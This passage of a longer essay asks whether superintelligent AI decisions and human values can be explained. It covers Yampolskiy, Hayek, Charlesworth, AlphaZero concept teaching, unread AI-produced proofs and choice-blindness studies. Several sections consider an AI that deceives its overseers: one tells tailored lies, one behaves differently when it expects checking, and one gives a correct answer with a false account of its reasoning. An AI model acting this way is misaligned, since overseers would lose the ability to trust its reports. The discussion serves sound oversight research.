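In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy makes two claims about certain AI decisions. Unexplainability means that nobody can give an explanation of them that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of them. The two claims are equivalent when the listener is human, but he argues for the first mainly from the size of the explanation and for the second from the limits of the listener. He exempts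 simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

### The demand for full accuracy

His main example is a neural network (a program that uses numerical weights learned in training) that decides whether to grant a mortgage. Suppose it considers a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and weight would be accurate but useless. Naming only the two facts that counted most would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. A system that weighed billions of factors would face the same choice on a larger scale.

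Yampolskiy then argues that even the most skilled explainer could not always avoid this choice. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as lossless compression, like zipping a file so that the recipient can restore it exactly. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can give every string of length N a shorter code of its own. Some strings therefore cannot be compressed, and he concludes that some decisions cannot be explained.

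The arithmetic is right, and it would support an even stronger claim, because any given method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten digits or more. But the strings that can't be shortened are the ones without a pattern. Text and photographs can be compressed because they are full of patterns, and a trained network must contain some too, or it could not handle cases it had never seen. So the argument shows that some possible decision rules have no short description, but not that a superintelligence would use one of them.

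An explanation also does not have to let the listener rebuild the model. Yampolskiy himself imagines a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. That explanation leaves out everything about the program, yet a patient club player could check all of it. He also considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, but objects that these would not always be the best ones, which could itself be unsafe. This is a real drawback, but people who cannot understand the better decision may also be unable to tell that it is better.

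He also argues that a person can never fully understand some possible minds because they have too many states. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some of the infinitely many possible minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle (ten letters cannot go into nine pigeonholes without two of them sharing), a person cannot have a separate mental state for each state of such a mind.

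The pigeonhole principle prevents people from carrying a complete copy of a larger mind in their heads, but it doesn't rule out understanding one. If it did, it would also rule out understanding a mileage counter with enough wheels, which has more possible readings than a brain has states. Yet anyone who knows that each wheel moves forward one place when the wheel to its right passes from nine to zero understands all the readings, because a rule can cover more cases than anyone could hold in mind.

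Ordinary explanations are also not fully accurate. A forecaster may say that it rained because moist air rose over the hills and cooled. She leaves out almost everything about the air and could not say where any particular drop would land. A modern operating system may have tens of millions of lines of code. No programmer knows them all, but programmers still repair operating systems. Yampolskiy replies that there is a "huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it." How much that difference matters depends on what the listener needs to know.

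### When a short explanation is enough

Suppose, for simplicity, that the mortgage system adds up a score and refuses anyone who scores below zero. One applicant loses 40 points for his low income and 25 for his debts. The other 98 facts about him can add at most 50 points in total, so the system would refuse him whatever they were. An explanation that mentions only his income and debts leaves out those other facts, but it is enough to show why he was refused.

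A second applicant loses 30 points for income, 20 for debts and 3 for her postcode, and gains 51 from the other 97 facts. Her score is −2, so the system refuses her too. An explanation that names income and debts, again the two largest items against her, is still true. But without the postcode she would have scored +1 and got the loan. If the postcode stands in for race, the bank may have broken the law, and the explanation leaves out the one fact that would reveal it.

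Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. An engineer could have accurately explained nearly every line of that software, including how it managed fuel, temperature and exhaust, and left out only the part that detected the test.

A simplified explanation is therefore safest when the listener chooses what to ask. The second applicant could ask for a new decision with only the postcode changed. Designers testing whether a system is honest could likewise change one circumstance at a time, such as whether the system has reason to think anyone will check its answer. They would then be relying on what the system did as well as on its explanation of why.

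Yampolskiy worries that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to particular listeners, and that people used to accepting its answers without explanation would not notice when the answers became manipulative. This worry is serious, but it does not depend on either of his impossibility claims, because a system could lie even about a decision that has a simple explanation.

### Limits of the listener

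Yampolskiy supports the second claim by comparing people of different abilities. Universities select students by test scores, and the average score on the quantitative part of one American graduate admissions test is 163 for applicants in the mathematical sciences and 148 for those in history. Adults who explain difficult things to small children have to simplify heavily or say something false, such as that a stork brings babies. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and the cleverest human may be larger than these gaps between people. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that needs an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high.

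An IQ score gives a person's place among other people. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and if scores followed the bell curve that far, fewer than one person in 10^23 would reach it. Nobody scores that high for the scale to be calibrated against, so there is no way to say that a concept "needs" an IQ of 250.

The comparison with children is better, but it also provides a counterexample. If a parent tells a child that a baby grows from a seed from the father and an egg from the mother, the explanation leaves out DNA, but it is roughly true and the child can build on it later. The stork story is no simpler, and it is false. A listener who cannot understand the whole truth can still be better or worse informed, depending on what the speaker chooses to say.

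Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the mapping need not preserve what the decisions mean, which seems to invalidate the inference. A computer makes a decision through a finite series of steps, and a log of those steps is an accurate, though possibly very long, account of how it did so. Such an account could still be too long to understand. Yampolskiy points out that one could turn any network into an enormous tree of "if" statements that people could read but not understand.

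### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn proposed a limit on understanding that more reading time would not remove. He called a mind cognitively closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot, so it would be odd if people could grasp everything. McGinn thought people were closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. They know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he thought no concept they could form from either source would connect the two. He did not think the property was supernatural, and a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

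The physicist David Deutsch rejected such limits in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He compares minds to computers. Any computer that can perform a small set of basic operations can run every program that any other computer can run, if it has enough memory and time, so a better one is only larger or faster. He thinks minds that can create explanations are universal in a similar way. People who are short of memory or speed can write things down or build machines to help them. In his view, claiming that something has an explanation people could never grasp, even with such help, is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

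The step from computers to minds is the hardest to defend. A clerk with a pencil could carry out every instruction of a chess program without ever learning that the program plays chess, so being able to execute any program doesn't mean being able to understand it. Deutsch must also claim that human creativity will eventually find the right concepts for anything, which the history of science supports but cannot prove. Nobody can support McGinn's opposing view with an example, because giving an example of a truth that people can't grasp would require grasping it.

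Much of this dispute matters little for control, because Deutsch's claim is about what people could understand eventually. Yampolskiy allows that people and superintelligent machines may be the same class of computer "given infinite time", but argues that people would still fail in practice. He contrasts the seven or so items that a person can hold in short-term memory with the trillion that a machine might hold. A person could store the trillion items on paper, but would still have to combine them a few at a time. A person reading 20 pages a day would take 34 years to finish a 250,000-page explanation, and a self-improving system might have replaced itself many times by then. People could use faster computers to read the explanation, but they would then have to trust those computers.

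Closure would not always prevent control, either. A woman who knows no physics can still catch a physicist lying about where he was last night, because she has the concepts the question requires, but she would find it much harder to catch him lying about physics. Similarly, if a superintelligence used concepts that people lack, people might be able to check its honesty on everyday matters but have no direct way to check it on the matters they built it to handle.

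### The case that intelligence is intelligible

A more general question is whether people could understand how intelligence works, even if they could not follow every decision of an intelligent system. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that they could. The site accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They give four reasons:

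- People who called something unknowable have usually been wrong. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that life depended on a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry.
- Intelligence has regularities. Much the same genes gave people brains that could chip stone axes and brains that could design nuclear reactors, whereas bees build hives and cannot build dams. This suggests a common principle and not a separate trick for each task.
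- Human minds have a structure that scientists have not yet described. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain can. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke again and again in the same words, as if a stable calculation produced it.
- Researchers have already made progress. They have exact theories of how to trade off the simplicity of a hypothesis against its fit with the evidence, and they understand all the principles at work in Deep Blue because programmers wrote it by hand.

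The first reason is the weakest, because a list of solved mysteries leaves out the unsolved ones. The second and third are better evidence, since it is hard to see how a process could succeed so reliably at so many tasks without any pattern to discover. Deep Blue shows that people can understand how a system works even when they cannot predict its moves.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some intelligent systems may have no short description. They grant that a large language model might produce one behaviour through machinery in a thousand different places, and that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study. They compare intelligence to fire. People know what fire is and how to use it, though perhaps nobody will ever look at a log and say which fragment will become the first ember to float away. The comparison is fair, but individual embers can matter, since one can set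 a thatched roof alight. Similarly, people might have a general science of intelligence and still be unable to predict whether a particular version of a system will deceive its owners on a particular occasion.

Yudkowsky and Soares say in If Anyone Builds It that their main argument does not depend on whether intelligence is intelligible. They expect disaster because people keep making more capable computers that they do not control. For them, the question matters mainly once people have stopped the race to build superintelligence. If intelligence is intelligible, scientists might then develop a mature theory of it and solve the control problem, though they think humanity is nowhere near doing so. A pessimist about control can therefore give up the claim that superintelligence is beyond human understanding, which would be a reason never to build it, and still argue for waiting because people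 will not understand it in time.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Experiments with Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero offer some evidence on whether people can learn ideas from a machine that surpasses them. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts had still formed inside it. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that the program had and people lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

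They found the concepts in three steps:

1. They compared the network's internal activity along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with its activity along lines that it considered and rejected. A candidate concept was a pattern in this activity that was stronger, at every step, in the chosen line. (In planning to avoid something, the pattern is weaker.)
2. They tested whether a machine could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, and it had to improve on new positions after training on examples. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
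3. They removed concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could. This took out another 27.1% of those that were left.

So about 17 in every thousand candidate concepts remained. The grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

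| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero got the bishop to the same square, but first moved it elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn. The advance weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. Although the plan is hard to find, it is not hard to follow once someone points it out.

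Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because there were only four participants and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for stranger moves, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. The results cannot show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, since the researchers had selected concepts that another network could learn. (Many of those they discarded may have been familiar ideas, or patterns that applied only to a single position.)

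The grandmasters also learned from examples, not an explanation. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples of a concept have in common. The grandmasters gained a skill that neither they nor their teachers could fully put into words. That skill is enough to play better chess, where the result shows whether the idea was sound. It would be less useful to designers who wanted to know why a system chose one plan over another.

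### Proofs that nobody has read

In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians faced the reverse situation, in which a computer could confirm a result before any person understood it. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had shown that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that formalising and checking the proof took a further 17 hours. A human referee might need months to check a proof that difficult.

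A month later OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, and that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers within two days, after experts found a significant error. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but worried about the majority that no computer had checked. Those papers most needed human readers, and some were very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin."

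On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of 17 million lines of Lean code. Written out for people, the argument would fill about 250,000 pages, according to *From Solving to "Digesting"* in Nautilus. Its author, a mathematician for 45 years, expects that his colleagues will need a while to convince themselves the proof is correct. He fears that understanding could vanish now that machines can supply proofs, because mathematicians have come to give more prestige to proving a result than to understanding why it is true.

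These cases are good evidence that length and poor writing can put an explanation out of reach, but none of the complaints identifies an idea that people could not learn, so they are not evidence of cognitive closure. Human mathematicians had already produced something similar in their classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, which took about a hundred authors and more than ten thousand pages. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reported that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted called the October release the beginning of human understanding, not its completion. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford thinks that people should preserve their ability to understand mathematics but need not protect unsolved problems for humans to solve.

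With a Lean proof, people can know that a theorem is true without following the argument, as long as they understand the theorem and the definitions in it, which is much less to read than 17 million lines. But Lean does not check the explanation that comes with the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen demonstrated this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with an incorrect proof to write in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. The model produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a different proof from the one they had supplied.

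Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. At one point the written proof bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. The researchers conclude that the Lean version does not verify the written proof, but they do not say the written proof is wrong. They also prove that no general procedure can translate mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language, a problem they rank as harder than the halting problem. This is again a worst-case result, and a mathematician can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version, as they did.

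Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mathematicians would then have a true theorem and a written explanation that might be right but that nobody had yet verified. A superintelligence could likewise give people a correct answer and a false account of how it reached that answer, and checking the answer would not reveal that the account was false. That may not matter to an engineer who only wants to know whether a bridge will stand, but designers who want to know whether the system is honest have to check the account too.

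## Can people fully understand their own minds?

Designers who want an honest AI have to take their standard of honesty from human minds, because there is no other source. If people cannot fully understand those minds, part of the standard may be hidden from them. Some defenders of the self-knowledge premise argue that no mind could explain itself. Others point to experiments in which people were wrong about why they did something.

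### Hayek's argument from complexity

In his 1952 book on theoretical psychology, *The Sensory Order*, the economist Friedrich Hayek described the brain as an apparatus for classifying things. On his account, people perceive something by sorting it into classes that past experience has formed, and they explain it by building a model from things they have already sorted. He argued that such an apparatus must be more complex than anything it classifies, and therefore that no brain can fully explain itself.

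Hayek's simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has one length, but the machine must be able to respond differently to many. The gap grows quickly with the number of properties. If objects can differ in ten yes-or-no ways, a machine that treats every combination differently needs 2^10, or 1,024, different responses. Hayek measured an object's complexity by the number of classes it falls under, and the machine's by the number of classes it must respond to differently. By these measures, the machine is always more complex than the objects it sorts, so a brain that explained itself would have to be more complex than itself.

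He also described a calculator whose largest possible result is 999,999,999. It can reach that result by adding two different numbers in 500,000,000 ways, and the result just below it in 499,999,999 ways. Those sums alone number 999,999,999, so once sums with smaller results are included, the total is too large for the calculator to display.

Hayek distinguished explaining the principle on which something works from explaining its behaviour in detail. Someone who knows the principle of clockwork can say why the hands turn at a constant speed, but cannot say exactly how fast a clock will run before anyone has built it. With clocks, people can usually add as much detail as they need. With the brain, he thought, they could learn the principle but could never work out in detail what a particular brain will do, at least if they had only a brain of the same kind to do it with.

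The proof counts the object's features but the machine's possible responses, so it compares unlike things. Ten detectors, one for each feature, can produce 1,024 different responses, so counting the machine's parts instead of its responses gives ten for both. A machine would run out of responses if it had to respond differently to every possible machine of its own kind, but a brain that explains itself has to describe only one brain. The calculator's limit is similarly superficial. The number of sums it can do with two different numbers, about 250,000,000,000,000,000, does not fit on its display, but it could work out that number in two halves while somebody wrote them down.

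Hayek also argued that nobody can explain one part of a mind in purely physical terms without explaining all of it, because each mental process gets its character from its relations to the others. If he is right, designers who wanted such an explanation could not study only the part that recognises lies, but they do not need one. For example, physiologists can explain why a colour-blind man confuses red and green by a faulty pigment in his eye. That explanation would not satisfy Hayek, because it still relies on the ideas of red and green, but it is good enough to predict which colours the man will confuse.

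Hayek himself thought people might get around this limit if they knew the principle of the brain, by building a machine that reproduced its action and predicted what it would do. He compared this to building a calculating machine, where, before the results appear, "we know only that they will satisfy certain conditions." Designers of an honest AI likewise want to know that its answers will satisfy certain conditions before they see them.

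Gary Dempsey, in *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, reads Hayek as showing that no machine could ever predict the mind, which is more than this passage supports. He compares the mind to the weather, where tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. Even with perfect sensors one foot apart throughout the atmosphere, a computer could not predict whether it would rain in Princeton, New Jersey, on a given day a month later. Particular thoughts may well be this unpredictable, but a lasting trait is more like a climate, and anyone can predict that Princeton will be warmer in July than in January.

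### Programs that contain their own description

In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem which implies that a computer program can contain a full description of itself. For programs, this answers another argument that nothing can fully describe itself, which is that the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Yampolskiy similarly worries that a complete self-model would use up a system's memory.

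A self-printing program shows how. The simplest attempt fails, because a command to print some text must contain the text, and the text would have to contain the command. But consider this instruction:

Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction will write all of it down, including the part in quotation marks. This doesn't lead to an endless regress because the same words are used twice, once as a command and once as the text the command acts on. Programmers have written programs like this in many languages.

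Kleene's recursion theorem is more general. For any task that a computer can perform on the text of a program, such as counting its instructions or running it for a thousand steps, there is a program that performs that task on its own text. The text may not include everything the program has in memory at a given moment, but it specifies how the program will respond to every input.

So a system's size and complexity don't prevent it from holding a complete description of how it works, but it may still not understand that description. A program that prints its own code understands nothing, and Turing's result about halting means that even a program with its own full code cannot answer every question about what programs will do. Still, a self-improving AI would start with an advantage over its makers because it could read its own code, while people cannot find out how their own brains are wired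 just by thinking.

However, people can study brains with instruments, and many people can study the same brain. Hayek's limit applies to a brain explained "by means of the same brain", and he accepted that a more complex brain might explain a simpler one. A thousand scientists with microscopes, computers and a library are together more complex than the one brain they are studying. Each scientist would know only part of the explanation, just as each programmer who works on an operating system knows only part of it.

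### Gödel's theorem and the blind spot

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by rules that a computer can check. If such a system includes ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem does not directly show that minds have a similar limit, though it may seem to prove that people cannot confirm their own reasoning is sound. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical problems that the mind can never solve.

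In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth objects that the theorem would apply to people only if they never made mistakes and reasoned solely by formal rules. Neither is true. Mathematicians published proofs in 1879 and 1880 that four colours are enough for any flat map, and each proof stood for more than ten years before somebody showed it was wrong.

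A formal system that contains even one contradiction can prove anything. Suppose somebody accepts both that a shop is open and that it is not. If the shop is open, then either the shop is open or 0 = 1. But the shop is not open, so 0 = 1. An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency in the same way, and Gödel's theorem does not limit it. People often contradict themselves without believing that 0 = 1, so they are not formal systems of this kind.

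The phrase "what people can prove" can also lead to a paradox. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) shows this with the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true." If the sentence were false, a human could correctly prove it, so it would be true. The sentence must therefore be true. But a human has just proved that it is true, which makes it false. Arguments about the limits of human proof can easily produce this paradox unless they define proof exactly, and nobody has an exact definition that covers everything people do when they reason.

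Charlesworth offers a different theorem, which allows for mistakes. It implies that either human cognition is not computational or it has a specific blind spot about itself, or both. Suppose that Ben's cognition is computational, so that some program gives exactly the answers that Ben would give. The idea of the proof is to build a question about that program which Ben must get wrong:

1. An engineer writes a second program, D, which can refer to its own text in the way that Kleene's theorem allows.
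2. D asks the simulated Ben to choose between two statements: "D will eventually stop" and "D will never stop."
3. If he says that D will stop, D runs for ever. If he says that it will never stop, D stops at once.
4. If he never answers, D waits for ever. The correct answer is then that D never stops, but he has not given it.
5. The real Ben answers exactly as the simulated one does, so he cannot answer correctly either.

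The abstaining checker in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof faces the same problem, but the argument about Ben doesn't assume that he is accurate. It holds even if he is confused about everything else.

Charlesworth connects the theorem with understanding through a standard from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that a person does not really understand something until he has taught it to a computer. If Ben's mind is not computational, nobody can teach it to a computer. If it is, there is a truth about its simulation that Ben cannot master. By this standard, Ben cannot fully understand himself in either case.

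Charlesworth published an earlier theorem in 2006 about what an agent can prove. Suppose a person could work out what a program would say about every halting problem, and could prove whether each answer was right. Charlesworth showed that the person could then also prove that the program lacks the person's own ability to solve such problems. So nobody can have this complete an understanding of a program that matches their ability.

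These results are correct, but they show very little about values. Ben cannot correctly answer whether one enormous program will stop, and even if he knew everything about what he values and why, he could still get this wrong. Charlesworth points out that Ben might well agree with the correct statement if somebody showed it to him on its own and did not ask him to choose between the two. The theorem also applies to any finite group of people considered as a single agent, and even to a rock, which has the blind spot because it never answers anything. Since rocks have this limitation too, it cannot be what prevents people from defining honesty.

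### What people know about their own reasons

Psychology offers better evidence for the self-knowledge premise. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their choices. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied that it had made a difference when asked about it directly.

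Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Most of them soon thought of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third later mentioned the hint.

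Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain their own behaviour are often applying a theory about what usually causes such behaviour, rather than reporting what they have observed in themselves. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard a situation described tended to give the same explanations as participants. If introspection revealed the real causes, the participants' explanations should have been more accurate than the outsiders'.

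Critics have narrowed this conclusion:

- Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that several of the experiments expected too much. If an influence shows up only when researchers compare two groups, a person who has been in one of the groups cannot be expected to notice it.
- K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts quite accurately while they are solving a problem. They do much worse when somebody asks them afterwards why they did something.
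- Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right. If they examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer the latest pair, position affected the choice only through their judgement of quality, which is the reason they gave.

So the shoppers may have known what they were thinking when they chose and still not have known why the last pair seemed better.

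Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported a more surprising failure, which they called choice blindness, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

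Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those who said later that they had suspected something. The rest of the time they explained a choice they had not made, and their explanations were about as detailed and confident as those they gave for their real choices. One participant said he had picked a woman because he liked earrings, although the woman he had really picked wore none.

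The preference in that experiment was slight, and a person who trusts the experimenter may not check the photograph. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. With this help, people noticed the swap in 80% of cases. Careful introspection is therefore much more reliable than careless introspection, and the original figures partly reflect carelessness.

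People can also fail to notice when their moral opinions are reversed, though one might expect these to be harder to swap than opinions about faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to rate statements about moral questions, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When the participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had just expressed.

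These findings are a problem for a designer who plans to ask people what they value and write down the answers, because people may confidently state reasons they have just invented. But the experiments mostly test whether people can explain or remember a judgement, and do not test whether they can make the same judgement again. People who cannot say what makes a remark misleading may still identify misleading remarks reliably, and somebody else could then study their standard by looking at which remarks they pick.

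### What a map of the brain leaves out

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues tested how well that map predicts the flow of signals by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the activity of the others. Their *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis Elegans* (2023) covers 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside the mapped connections.

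For decades biologists had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm's very small nervous system, but it was not enough to predict which neurons would respond when one fired, let alone what the worm would do. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections in roughly a cubic millimetre of human cortex, about a millionth of a brain.

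Wiring maps can still explain some behaviour. Also in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain from its wiring and correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and help to start feeding. Researchers cannot yet explain in this way how a person decides whether a half-truth counts as a lie, but the results do not suggest that this gap is permanent. They support Hayek's distinction between principle and detail better than they support his claim that people can never get from one to the other.

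### Preferences and mistakes

If people cannot state their values reliably and scientists cannot yet read them from the brain, a machine might infer them from what people do. In this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, the machine uses a person's actions to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each possible action in each situation by how much the person wants it. But people make mistakes. A man who loses his savings at roulette presumably did not want to lose them, so the machine cannot assume that people want the results of their actions.

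The machine therefore has to work out two things at once: what the person wants, and how the person gets from wants to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second thing a planner. It includes all of the person's skill, biases and errors. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then

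p(R) = π.

The machine can observe only the person's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. They assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

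Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold, which means giving up the hand, or call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards. She calls. Two hypotheses fit:

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| What she hopes for | To win the hand | To lose it and flatter him |
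| How she judges who is ahead | By the cards, which suggest that she is | By his confidence, which suggests that he is |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

The two reward functions are exact opposites, so a machine that inferred the wrong one and tried to help Alice would do the reverse of what she wanted. Whether she made a mistake also depends on which hypothesis is true. If she turns out to have the better hand, she judged well under the first hypothesis and badly under the second.

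When two theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Some absurd accounts of a person are then about as short as any account can be:

- She wants nothing and acts as she does for no reason.
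- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she never makes a mistake.
- At every moment she wants to avoid what she is doing, and she always fails.

They argue that a realistic account would have to be longer because it must specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of those people would have to include that difference.

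They acknowledge that the claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, but they prove a related result that does not depend on it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the account. For example, Garry Kasparov's record fits the account that he wanted to win at chess and was brilliant at it, but it also fits the account that he wanted to lose and was terrible at losing. The second account is absurd, but it is hardly longer than the first.

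Nobody takes the second account seriously, which suggests a possible solution. People constantly judge what others want and whether others have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions, which they call normative assumptions. One might be that people who spend years practising something are usually trying to succeed at it. If designers could give a machine a few such assumptions, it might learn the rest from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is no reason for despair.

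A friend of Alice's would use such assumptions without noticing. The friend might watch her on another evening when she could see Bob's cards and, if she called only when she was ahead, conclude that she wanted money. That is sensible, but it assumes that Alice wants the same thing on both evenings and isn't pursuing it in some perverse way. Someone could also look inside the decision process. If Alice were a program, a programmer could check whether she used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances. With a human Alice, this would require a neuroscientist who could identify which brain activity was an estimate and what it was an estimate of.

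The shared assumptions are not shared by everyone, however, and one person's judgements can conflict. In an American survey in 1948, 37% of people said that the United States should let communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it. When the interviewer first asked whether Russia should let American reporters in, the figure was 73%. Perhaps the first group had forgotten about fairness, or perhaps the second group felt pressure to be consistent. To say which answer shows what Americans really valued, somebody has to decide which group was making the mistake. (Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, is partly an attempt to deal with conflicts like this.)

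### Values learned from writing

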